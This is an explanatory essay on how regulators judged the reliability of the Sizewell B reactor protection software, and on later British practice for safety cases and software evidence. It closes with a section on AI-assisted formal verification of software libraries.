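The calculations that turn doubt into risk were not available in time for Sizewell B. In the early 1990s its operator, Nuclear Electric, had to convince the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then the regulator, that a computer was dependable enough to protect the reactor. They settled the matter by judgement, and Littlewood later presented the work on worst-case doubt as a response to questions this had left open.

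Much of the published account comes from people who took part. Littlewood joined the discussions about testing the system and later chaired the 1998 study group. Two NII inspectors served the group as observer and technical secretary. The group urged everyone involved in the licensing to record the experience in detail while memories were fresh.

### Dividing up one in ten million

Sizewell B needed protection that would fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explained where such figures come from. Many national regulators want a plant to release radioactive material less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. If each of these would cause a release unless the protection worked, the sum in round numbers is:

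10 faults a year × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ releases a year

No single system could support a claim of 10⁻⁷. British practice was to claim no better than 10⁻⁵ for a system made of identical channels, because one design fault can make them all fail. The primary protection system at Sizewell B had four channels, each running the same software of about 100,000 lines. The designers therefore added a secondary system without computers, which used "established United Kingdom technology", according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament.

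According to Littlewood's 2007 lecture, the original plan required a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ from the primary system and 10⁻³ from the secondary. If the two systems fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻⁷. Independence is easier to believe of a computer and a set of hard-wired circuits than of two programs.

In a written answer in Hansard (1989), a minister explained that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones. The computer-based primary system would therefore be the only protection against the rarest faults, which may be tolerable because they are so rare. If a fault occurs once in a thousand years and the computer misses one demand in a thousand, the reactor goes unprotected once in a million years.

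### The evidence

The NII's principles included a "special case procedure" for equipment that engineers cannot justify by traditional means. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains how the inspectorate developed a version of this procedure for protection software and applied it to the reactor. The operator had to build a case with several legs. A minister's answer in Hansard (*Sizewell B*) summarised the requirements as excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing.

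Events in Canada had made the British inspectors more demanding. Canadian regulators decided to apply IEC 880, the international standard for nuclear software, to the Darlington station when the work was already well advanced, and then required a great deal of extra evidence. Welbourne wrote that the British regulators had learnt from this.

Some of the Sizewell B evidence was about the development process. Under the special case procedure, the NII expected to see that the developers had followed accepted standards and a quality plan, and that reviewers could trace every design feature back to a requirement.

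Nuclear Electric also commissioned an extensive static analysis, an examination of the code without running it. The analysts used the MALPAS tool, which translates a program into an intermediate language and traces how control and data flow through it. This helps analysts work out what equations the code computes and compare them with the specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work, the tool's first large-scale use. The analysts read the source code, but the reactor runs machine code, so engineers also had to show that the two matched.

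In intensive testing, a test harness fed the software random sequences of plant signals, with each test taking about five minutes. But these tests did not reproduce the mix of demands that the reactor would face in service, so they could not be used to estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Finally, Nuclear Electric arranged an independent assessment that took about as much effort as developing the system. In the defence industry, such assessments might take a few percent of the development budget. Littlewood and colleagues noted that the assessors used different techniques and produced different evidence from the developer, so part of the assessment became a separate leg of the safety case. Welbourne quoted 250 person-years for the demonstration the regulators required, or one for every 400 lines of code.

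*Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported on an open letter that the British Computer Society sent to the NII in January 1993. The society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1993), the NII believed it was already dealing with any safety issues the letter raised.

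### Why the regulator accepted one in a thousand

In 1991 the NII judged that it could credit protection software with a pfd just below 10⁻⁴ if the software fully satisfied the special case procedure. It did not think that available techniques could support 10⁻⁵, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use. Any weakness in the evidence would therefore count against a claim of 10⁻⁴. For safety-critical systems, the inspectors also wanted more evidence than the claim strictly needed.

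A claim of 10⁻⁴ for the Sizewell B primary had no such margin, which probably explains why the regulators, as Littlewood described it, were not confident enough in 10⁻⁴ but were prepared to accept 10⁻³. They seemed to be informally making the kind of discount that, under the worst-case bound, requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Littlewood considered the regulators honest and extremely competent, but he was left asking how confident they had been and how confident they had needed to be.

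With 10⁻³ for each system, the combined figure was only 10⁻⁶, ten times worse than the plant needed. The NII licensed the reactor after assessors judged the secondary to be ten times better than they had thought:

| | Primary (software) | Secondary (hard-wired) | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| After the NII's decision on the primary | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
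| Final claim | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

In this account, the dependability that engineers could claim fell by a factor of ten for the primary system and rose by the same factor for the secondary, although the equipment and its actual dependability had not changed.

It is fair to be suspicious of a reassessment that supplies exactly the missing factor of ten, because the secondary system might not have been re-examined if the NII had accepted the original claim for the primary. But it is reasonable to consider claiming more reliability for a simple hard-wired system, because assessors can more easily believe that it is free of design faults.

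The exchange also did not help with faults that the secondary system did not cover. If the division of work announced in 1989 still applied, the accepted chance of failure for the rarest faults became ten times higher. The NII could allow for this through sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the assumed reliability of the computer to see how much the risk from the whole plant changes. Littlewood and colleagues cited Sizewell B as a plant where redundancy in the design could make the overall risk insensitive to such changes.

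French regulators approved a similar computer without settling on a reliability figure. Littlewood and colleagues visited the French safety institute in 1996 and learned that EDF, the electricity company, had persuaded it that nobody could yet produce meaningful figures for such software. The institute considered the system good because of its operating experience, design and development, and tests, which were not statistically representative. It had also used MALPAS, but on only part of the code. The French still required a separate backup for the more frequent faults. The visitors worked backwards from the French accident categories and calculated that the computer needed a pfd of about 10⁻³, the same as at Sizewell B. Welbourne believed that the French claimed 10⁻⁴.

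### The dispute over statistical testing

The assessors of the Sizewell B safety case, including the NII, agreed that the primary protection system's probability of failure on demand was no worse than 10⁻³. Others wanted Nuclear Electric to also run statistical tests, using simulated demands in realistic proportions, to gain more confidence in that figure.

These tests were clearly practical, given the 250 person-years spent on other work. Demonstrating 10⁻³ with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 failure-free demands, or 16 days at five minutes each. The original claim of 10⁻⁴ would take about 46,000 demands, or about 160 days on one test harness, not counting the work of preparing the demands and checking the results. Without such tests, the figure rested on expert judgement about what good development and clean analyses imply for reliability.

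The NII held that no method of measuring reliability by running the software was yet proven well enough to give a definitive result. The tests would also depend on a simulator. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) pointed out in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that the simulator must generate inputs with the right frequencies. Somebody has to estimate those frequencies for accidents that have never happened.

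Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be "no objective basis (or principle)" for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. The question was hard to resolve because the two sides had not agreed on a target level of confidence. If the NII had required 99%, for example, they could at least have argued about whether the existing evidence was enough.

Nuclear Electric eventually volunteered to do the tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the plan without naming the reactor, but the description fits Sizewell B. The system had to handle all of 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the minimum. Both sides accepted that the simulator was representative and that testers could judge each result correctly. The tests were separate from the licensing process, and Littlewood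 wrote in 2000 that the extensive statistical testing of the software took place after licensing, so the NII had accepted 10⁻³ without them.

The plan raised the question of what to do if the system failed. The NII would not license software with a known fault, so the engineers would have to repair it and test again. The usual rule was to start the count from zero, which sounds strict but ignores the bad news. A system whose pfd is exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it will pass eventually if the engineers keep trying. Littlewood and Wright proposed keeping the failure in the record, which changes the length of the next test:

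| Demand on which the system first fails | Failure-free demands then required |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

Under the proposal, a system that fails early must pass a longer test than the original, while one that fails late gets a shorter test. The shorter test is less cautious than starting again because the proposal assumes that the repair introduced no new fault. An assessor worried about both problems could insist on whichever test was longer.

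British practice has since moved towards the side that wanted statistical tests, and official guidance now recommends them. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes EDF's 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software for Hinkley Point C, a newer British reactor project, to reach 99% confidence. If all the tests succeed, the formula gives a pfd limit just below 10⁻⁴, the figure that the NII would not accept for Sizewell B. The university wrote this account to show the influence of its own research, but the plan is EDF's. Static analysis is also still used. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020) describes a contract to analyse the same system with MALPAS, in what would be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

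### What the operating record can show

Sizewell B began generating electricity in 1995. By 2007, Littlewood said, nobody had reported a software failure in operation. This record is reassuring, but it is very weak evidence for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, because a reactor protection system faces so few real demands.

French reactors of a similar type tripped about once a year each. If Sizewell B did the same, its protection system had faced about 12 real demands by 2007. The chance that it would handle all of them depends on its pfd as follows:

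| Actual pfd | Chance of 12 demands without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 98.8% |
| 10⁻² | 88.6% |
| 10⁻¹ | 28.2% |

The record makes a pfd of one in ten look doubtful, but a system with a pfd ten times the accepted figure would very probably have had the same clean history. The record also cannot show whether the NII was right to refuse a claim of 10⁻⁴, because systems with pfds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ would be almost impossible to tell apart. Pooling data from many reactors helps only a little. Welbourne cited 100 plant-years of successful operation for the French system, and about 100 real demands without a failure would give 99% confidence only that the pfd was below 0.045.

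A failure in service would have been far more informative. If the pfd was 10⁻³, the chance of any failure in the first 12 demands was only 1.2%, so even one failure would have cast serious doubt on the claim.

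## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and by what rule?

The nuclear regulator accepted the Sizewell B software without statistical tests, although others thought the tests would have given greater confidence. It could have asked for more evidence. Littlewood and colleagues explained that its inspectors could demand documents and withhold consent for the next stage of construction or operation. The inspectors judged safety cases against published principles that had no legal force, and a licensee could depart from a principle if it justified doing so.

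The safety case had to contain "sufficient" evidence. According to a note in the 1998 report, this means enough to give "a high degree of confidence in the achieved reliability", but the note doesn't specify how high. The study group left that to assessors' judgement and negotiation with the operator, rather than to ALARP.

### What the two sides can negotiate

An operator must show that the plant is acceptably safe, and this requirement is not negotiable. Littlewood and colleagues thought that only the margin beyond that minimum was vulnerable to negotiation. Within those limits, the operator and the regulator can discuss the size of the claim, the techniques, the independence of the checking and ways to make up for weaknesses.

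Lowering the claim is sometimes easier than finding more evidence for it. An operator that can't support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for its software can claim 10⁻³ and rely more on another part of the plant, as happened at Sizewell B.

The choice of techniques depends partly on the industry. The study group visited railway, aviation and nuclear organisations and found that they differed greatly in how much weight they gave to a good development process and to direct measurement of the finished software. A safety case that satisfied assessors in one British industry might not satisfy those in another. The amount of evidence required therefore seems to depend on an industry's habits as well as on how dangerous its systems are.

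Assessors' independence also varies. Nuclear Electric paid for an assessment as large as the development work, whereas in American aviation some of the manufacturer's own staff report directly to the regulator. If checks show that part of the development was poor, the operator can offer extra work aimed at that weakness, such as a new code review if the developers kept poor records of their own.

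Littlewood and colleagues wanted the licensee and the regulator to agree early on what the case would contain and how the regulator would judge it. This protects the licensee from late demands like those at Darlington. It also protects the regulator, because a licensee that has committed to certain tests can't choose its evidence after seeing which results are favourable.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

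The study group also wanted official guidance to define an "adequate" demonstration, so that people could justify decisions about how much evidence to collect. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had taken part in the study, later summarised this as a recommendation to adopt ACARP alongside ALARP.

The simplest way to apply this rule would be to copy ALARP. An operator would have to collect any further evidence that could increase confidence, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At Sizewell B, Nuclear Electric would then have had to run the statistical tests or justify leaving them out. The tests needed little running time compared with the rest of the work on the safety case, so it would have been hard to call their cost grossly disproportionate.

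The worst-case bound on doubt converts confidence into a probability of failure, which can be compared with cost. Suppose successful tests would raise an assessor's confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ from 95% to 99%. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand would fall from about 0.051 to 0.011, and the operator could weigh that reduction against the cost of the tests, as it would when deciding whether to buy a new pump. On this reading, ACARP is almost ALARP applied to risk as the assessor sees it, and the two rules are less separate than the 1998 report suggests.

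ACARP would also need a minimum level of confidence. Evidence is hardest to obtain for new and complicated systems, so "reasonably practicable" confidence could be lowest for the systems people understand least. ALARP has a similar limit, since some risks are intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. Without such a limit for confidence, an operator could argue that 60% was enough because 90% was too expensive.

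The wording may also lead operators to look for evidence that is likely to be reassuring, because it tells them to become as confident as possible. A good test could show the claim to be false, and it sometimes leaves everyone less confident. A better rule would require operators to look for the truth as thoroughly as is reasonably practicable.

Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a different rule, proposed by Rob Weaver. Developers choose one of several confidence levels for the main safety claim, based on how serious a failure would be. They then work out what level each supporting claim needs. In Weaver's tables, for example, two different kinds of level 3 evidence can together support a level 4 claim. Unlike ACARP alone, this rule connects the threshold to the harm that a wrong decision could cause. But Weaver had no evidence that the tables were sound and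 offered them only as one possible approach.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, nobody had adopted ACARP by 2007, although Britain's defence standards had begun to recognise the role of confidence. The nuclear regulator has since adopted something close to it without using the name.

### The British nuclear guide

ONR inspectors use the guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* to judge safety cases for software. The current issue dates from December 2023 and is due for review this month. It says the case should have two legs, both of which already appeared in the 2008 issue.

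For the first leg, which ONR calls "production excellence", the operator has to show that the developers followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function of the system. For the second, "independent confidence building", a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from theirs. This team also checks the development process and the testing.

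If the developers' work has a weakness, the operator must add "compensating activities" that target it. These don't count towards the second leg. The operator can use the same kind of technique for both, but the two uses must be suitably different, such as analysing the code with different tools.

Results from the second leg can also cast doubt on the first. When independent checks find many faults, ONR does not accept repairs alone, because the developers may have made similar mistakes elsewhere. The operator has to re-examine the development process and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. More work on one leg may reduce the work needed on the other, but both must be sound.

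ONR wants inspectors to discuss the techniques with the operator early and settle them for the whole project. If a new measure later appears that could significantly improve the plant's actual safety, the operator must still consider whether adopting it is reasonably practicable. A new technique that would only increase confidence in the plant's safety does not clearly qualify as such a measure.

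The guide also limits what an operator can claim. By default, ONR credits a computer-based system with a pfd no better than about 0.3, and the operator has to justify any lower figure. ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to nuclear safety, and a reactor's main protection system is typically in class 1.

| Class | Techniques ONR expects at first | Claim ONR accepts at first | Best claim with a stronger case |
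|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those for SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | Those for SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | Those for SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

In each class, the first claim is at the least demanding end of the band the techniques are meant for. This official discount for doubt is smaller than the reduction of at least two levels that Bloomfield and colleagues suggested for cases that rest mainly on judgement and compliance with a standard.

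ONR thinks current techniques can justify a claim no better than 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based system, though it would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved. When a function needs more protection, ONR normally expects a simple hardware-based system as a second line of defence. It still regards the independence of two complicated computer systems as an open question.

Unless the guide specifies otherwise, its failure probabilities are conservative, which ONR defines as 95–99% confidence. Operators usually use a "best estimate" with 50% confidence instead for the probabilistic model of the whole plant. Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50%.

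The same 46,000 tests can therefore support two figures for one system, 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%. The lower figure slightly understates the risk. For an assessor who began with the uniform prior, the average pfd after those tests, which is the chance of failure on the next demand, is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

### How far the guide answers the 1998 complaint

Littlewood and colleagues could find no principle for deciding whether Sizewell B needed statistical tests. Under the present guide, an operator in Nuclear Electric's position would find it harder to refuse them, because ONR "highly recommends" statistical testing. ONR also expects the case to justify the operator's confidence in the system and explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable. These expectations amount to ACARP, though the guide doesn't use the term, with 95% as a rough minimum for conservative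 claims.

The guide has no method, however, for deciding whether a case without such tests has reached 95%. The meaning of 99% confidence is clear when a system has passed 46,000 realistic tests, but much less clear when the case is built on code analysis and a good development process, which ONR thinks should be the main support for software. According to a common position of nuclear regulators, which ONR also publishes, it is widely accepted that testing and checking the finished code are not enough on their own. In practice, inspectors judge whether the evidence as a whole gives enough confidence for the claim.

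They also have to judge how much extra work on one leg makes up for less on the other, and whether to require 95% or 99% confidence. For a claim of 10⁻⁴, requiring 99% instead of 95% cuts the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand by a factor of about five.

The University of York's *Sufficient confidence*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, openly describes the required level of confidence as a subjective judgement. It calls for enough confidence to make a "defensible" decision. Graydon compared five ways of describing confidence, including SILs and probability distributions, and found none ideal for every purpose. Diemert and colleagues reported practitioners' doubts about numerical methods, and these doubts make the two sides of a negotiation less likely to use the same measure of confidence.

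### Setting a goal or fixing the activities

British defence projects follow Defence Standard 00-56, which sets a goal and leaves the contractor to decide how to reach it. The standard, as the Ministry of Defence (MOD) quotes it, defines a safety case as a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a particular use and environment. People on each project decide whether an argument is compelling.

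That freedom can leave a company that supplies software for somebody else's aircraft or ship unsure how much evidence the customer will want. Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, tried to reduce this uncertainty with detailed guidance on what defence suppliers should provide.

Civil aviation sets more of its evidence requirements in advance. Under DO-178C, the objectives developers must meet depend on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could kill many people, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. IEC 61508 is less rigid, because developers can omit a "highly recommended" technique if they can justify the omission to the assessors.

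Judgement is still necessary in aviation. The committee that wrote the guidelines had to decide which objectives were enough for each level, and developers have to agree their plan with assessors. Graydon points out that the assessors must also judge the results. For example, the guidelines require developers to check the longest time a program could take to run. Nobody can establish this time beyond all doubt for complicated software, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

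Fixed objectives therefore reduce how many decisions each project can reopen. This makes approval more predictable and leaves less room for a persuasive company to get easier terms. Fixed objectives work best when new systems resemble those the committee had in mind. A goal is more useful for an unusual system, provided the assessors know enough to recognise a bad argument.

British nuclear regulation combines the two approaches. ONR does not prescribe how to build a safety case, but its software guide has a table of claims and lists the techniques ONR expects. The government's nuclear taskforce found the system too complex and called for a return to a "genuinely non-prescriptive" one, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. ONR merged two general guides into one in June 2026, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove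 complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that changes to ONR's main principles would follow later that year.

The merged guide did not fundamentally change the standards ONR expects. The taskforce also wanted the government to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and an expert panel's findings on this will inform the new principles. A clearer limit on risk would help, but it would not determine how sure anyone must be that a plant meets it. If ONR also removes detailed expectations about evidence, inspectors and operators will have more to negotiate.

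### The Nimrod Review

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the aircraft's safety case in detail in an independent review published in 2009. ONR reproduces the review's general criticisms in an appendix to the 2026 guide and tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters.

Some of the criticisms were about who wrote and read safety cases. Owners routinely paid consultants to write long, obscure documents about aircraft the consultants might never have seen. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the most about them but had little say. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices.

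Haddon-Cave also found that poor safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling", because they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. Those written only to satisfy a requirement tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, made it central to her 2011 criticism of safety cases. She warned that engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe are likely to favour evidence that it is. Traditional safety engineering instead starts by looking for ways the system could cause harm.

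Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Haddon-Cave drew on an article by Tim Kelly, who had spent years developing methods for writing safety cases. Kelly warned of seven traps, including the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known problem because redesign would cost too much. He thought the biggest trap was treating the document as the goal. He also observed that projects often had people who could write an argument but lacked people who could challenge one.

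One reply is that these are failures to use safety cases properly. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash held that such regimes should encourage people "to think as actively as they can to reduce risks". A written argument also at least gives critics something specific to attack. Fixed requirements don't remove the problem, since people can meet a list of objectives as mechanically as they can fill in a safety case. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, under civil aviation's rules.

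This reply would be stronger if good safety cases were clearly the norm. But ONR's 2026 guide, drawing on previous experience, still lists symptoms of a poor one, including a "good news culture", weak arguments that explain away difficulties, and expert judgement aimed at a positive answer. These problems evidently continued after the Nimrod safety case, although the list doesn't show how common they are.

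A more practical reply is to make the search for objections part of the method, as Bloomfield and Rushby do with defeaters. Graydon describes a similar procedure in which developers record remaining doubts in a separate confidence argument, so that the doubts don't get lost in the main case. Some researchers also count how many of the known objections developers have dealt with, such as three out of four. Graydon notes that this score can be high even when the claim is probably false, if nobody has thought of the most serious objection. The method therefore depends on critics who want to find problems.

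The armed forces kept using safety cases and tried to teach people how these cases go wrong. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, devotes a chapter of its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to the Nimrod case and Kelly's traps.

### Does negotiation favour the side that knows more?

The developer usually knows far more about a system than the regulator, because it has the source code, the records of earlier faults and the engineers who made the design decisions. Littlewood and colleagues recognised a related danger, that an assessor who relies on subjective judgement may find it harder to resist pressure. An assessor who can't point to a rule has to explain to the developer why its expensive and apparently thorough work is still not enough.

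Off-the-shelf equipment makes the imbalance worse, because even the operator may lack the information. Independent analysts need the source code for some of their most useful checks, and a manufacturer with customers in many industries may have little reason to share it. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to get the code. If they cannot get it, they must show that there was no reasonably practicable alternative.

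The regulator's best protection is to make missing information count against the claim. ONR's starting limit of about 0.3 does this because an operator gets little credit for a system it can't explain. The cap of 10⁻⁴ stops a company from getting a much lower figure accepted through persuasive argument alone. Both limits are crude and will sometimes undervalue a good system, but an inspector can apply them without knowing as much as the developer.

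Independent checking also helps. The checking team must be independent of the supplier and of the people who wrote the specification, and for class 1 systems ONR wants separate experts to review whether the team chose the right checks. But the operator arranges the work and has an interest in the plant opening.

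## What does evidence cost, and when is more of it worth buying?

The operator who arranges the evidence usually also pays for it, so cost affects how much evidence an assessor sees. Littlewood and colleagues did not study costs in detail, but they described their effect on British safety cases. Given a choice of safety features, the operator tends to volunteer a cheaper one. Operators adopt cheap measures with little or no debate, even when the benefit is doubtful. When a measure is expensive, the operator is tempted to argue under ALARP that it is unnecessary, and the discussion can be long if the arguments are finely balanced.

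This affects only the margin above the minimum that every plant must demonstrate. But two equally dangerous plants can end up with different margins because a useful measure happened to be cheap at one of them.

The cost of evidence includes the safety case itself and any income lost while the plant waits for approval. Independent assessment alone can cost from a few percent of the development budget to as much as the development itself, as it did at Sizewell B.

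Littlewood and colleagues thought the industry could estimate such costs more systematically, since it already knew, for example, how the amount of testing grows with the strictness of the claim. Standish later built a tool for this in British defence, described in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (2020). Users rate the characteristics of each kind of evidence and enter its cost and time, and the program searches for efficient combinations. Standish concluded that a varied mix of evidence could match the compliance of a full process-based approach. The tool shows the trade-offs, but its results still depend on the users' judgement in rating the evidence.

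### The value of one more test

The assessor in an earlier example was 90% sure that a protection system had a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and thought there was a 10% chance that it was 10⁻². Those beliefs gave an average pfd of 0.00109. After 460 tests of the unchanged system without a failure, the average falls to about 0.00011. Another 460 tests without a failure reduce it only to 0.00010.

To decide when to stop, the operator needs some prices. Suppose that:

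- each test costs £2,000;
- the system will face 40 real demands in its lifetime, and each missed trip would cost £1 billion;
- if the system fails a test, the repair, delay and retesting cost £20 million and leave it with a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

A good system then has expected losses of £4 million over its lifetime (40 × 10⁻⁴ × £1 billion), and a bad one has expected losses of £400 million. Discovering that the system is bad therefore saves £376 million after paying for the repair. The next test has a one in a hundred chance of revealing a bad system, so its expected benefit is:

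P(the system is bad) × 0.01 × £376 million

The test costs £2,000 to run. A good system also has a one in 10,000 chance of failing it and needing a £20 million repair, which adds another £2,000 on average. The next test is worth running if its expected benefit is more than about £4,000.

| Tests passed so far | Chance that the system is bad | Average pfd | Expected benefit of the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
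| 0 | 10% | 0.00109 | £376,000 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 0.00049 | £148,000 |
| 230 | 1.1% | 0.00021 | £42,000 |
| 460 | 0.11% | 0.00011 | £4,300 |
| 920 | 0.001% | 0.00010 | £44 |

The operator should stop after about 470 tests. By then, testing has reduced the total expected cost, including tests and repairs, from about £44 million to about £8 million.

About 4.5% of good systems would fail at least one of the first 460 tests, compared with 99% of bad ones. Because the assessor expects most systems to be good, about 29% of the systems that fail would be good. A failure in a good system still reveals a real fault, but repairing it can't save more than the £4 million that a good system is expected to lose.

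The price of a test has little effect on how many tests are worth running. Each success reduces the odds that the system is bad by about 1%, so the benefit of the next test shrinks quickly. The operator should stop after about 530 tests if each cost £200 instead of £2,000, and after about 540 if they were free.

Who pays for an accident matters more. An operator that would bear only a tenth of the cost of a missed trip would stop after about 170 tests, when there is still a 2% chance that the system is bad. People living near the plant would bear most of that risk, which is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the operator, to decide when there is enough evidence.

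The assessor's beliefs matter too. This assessor has ruled out every pfd except 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², which no real assessor could do. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 63% chance of passing 460 tests, so an assessor who thought that pfd plausible might want thousands more tests.

### When to improve the system or claim less

Before testing, about nine tenths of the average pfd in the example came from the possibility that the system was bad, so evidence was worth collecting. After 460 tests, about nine tenths comes from the pfd of 10⁻⁴ that the system has even if it is good. More testing can't reduce that part, so an operator that needs a lower figure has to improve the system.

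Improving the system can also reduce the need for evidence. Suppose the operator adds a hard-wired backup that catches 99% of the demands the software misses, whether the software is good or bad. The expected losses before any testing fall from about £44 million to £0.44 million, so testing the software can save little. The operator now needs evidence that the backup works and is independent of the software, but this may be easier to get for simple hardware than for complicated software.

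If the operator can afford neither the evidence nor the improvement, it can make a weaker claim. At £2,000 a test, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence would cost £92 million, while demonstrating 10⁻³ would cost £9.2 million. The rest of the plant then has to provide the remaining risk reduction, as the secondary system did at Sizewell B.

The lower claim may be temporary. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested giving a system a provisional safety integrity level, raising it after a period of operation, and allowing for the greater interim risk in the risk analysis. Littlewood and Strigini suggested setting less strict requirements at first for some systems. The decision would then be openly about what risk society will accept, and nobody would have to stretch the technical evidence beyond what it could prove.

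This approach works only if normal use provides evidence fairly quickly. A system that runs all day in hundreds of vehicles might get a better rating within months. A reactor protection system with one demand a year would need 460 years of operation to match the tests in the example.

An operator can also restrict what the system does. This is often the best choice for off-the-shelf software, which is cheap to buy but can be expensive to justify. Littlewood and colleagues warned that the developer of the new system might have to write the missing specifications and design documents, and then do all the analyses the standard requires. They showed data on industrial systems, most of which fell short of SIL 2 and many of SIL 1. Those figures are uncertain because some failures were not dangerous and others probably went unreported. Some systems had hardly become more reliable after years of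 use, partly because their suppliers kept adding features. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that some organisations therefore first use off-the-shelf systems where a failure would not affect safety.

### Designing a system that is easy to assess

The design of the protection systems at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, left nobody able to approve later software changes. The cost of evidence therefore depends partly on the design, and a developer who considers that cost only after finishing the system has already determined much of it. Littlewood and colleagues thought that the features that make software dependable usually also make it easier to modify. They gave the exception of an automatic code generator, which can save work at first but make changes difficult if it is no longer available years later.

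In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini urged the industry to favour designs that make evidence easier to collect, and to design for both statistical testing and formal proof from the start. They noted that a nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control needs a huge network of interacting programs.

Designers of a protection system could, for example, put the code that trips the reactor on a separate computer from the code that draws the operators' displays. Only the trip program, which is smaller, then needs the most demanding evidence, and engineers can change a display without re-examining the safety case for the trip function. They could also make the software clear its memory after each demand, which makes it more reasonable to treat test demands as independent.

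These choices cost money and may rule out useful features. If a simpler design costs £4 million more but saves £1 million in evidence on each later change, it pays for itself after four changes. It is worth even more if nobody could approve any changes to the alternative.

### Faster tests and AI-written proofs

Some evidence, including long simulated tests, has become much cheaper since the 1998 report. But more tests can't remove doubts about the test equipment. In the example above, if there is a 1% chance that the test equipment reports success whatever the system does, the chance that the system is bad never falls below about 0.12%, however many tests it passes. Once tests are nearly free, the operator should spend its money on checking the equipment.

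The labor needed for formal proof has fallen even more suddenly. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with around 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. According to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, the engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. Langley argued that large language models can now do much of this work, because the form of a proof hardly matters once the statement to be proved is correct.

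Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed them huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The project worked as follows:

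1. Engineers combined a library and one of its fuzz tests into a single program.
2. They wrote a mathematical statement that this program never crashes, whatever input it receives.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
4. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proof.

Claude's no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs apply to every input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

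The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost, because the seL4 engineers proved that their program does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that it doesn't crash. Protection software could run for years without crashing and still fail to respond to a dangerous temperature.

The fuzz tests also limit the proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that each test covers only one way of using a library, so a proof can be correct while the library still has bugs. For example, a program that calls the same functions in a different order might crash. *Pre-QED* also provides statements that cover every permitted use of 29 libraries, but leaves proving them as a challenge for others.

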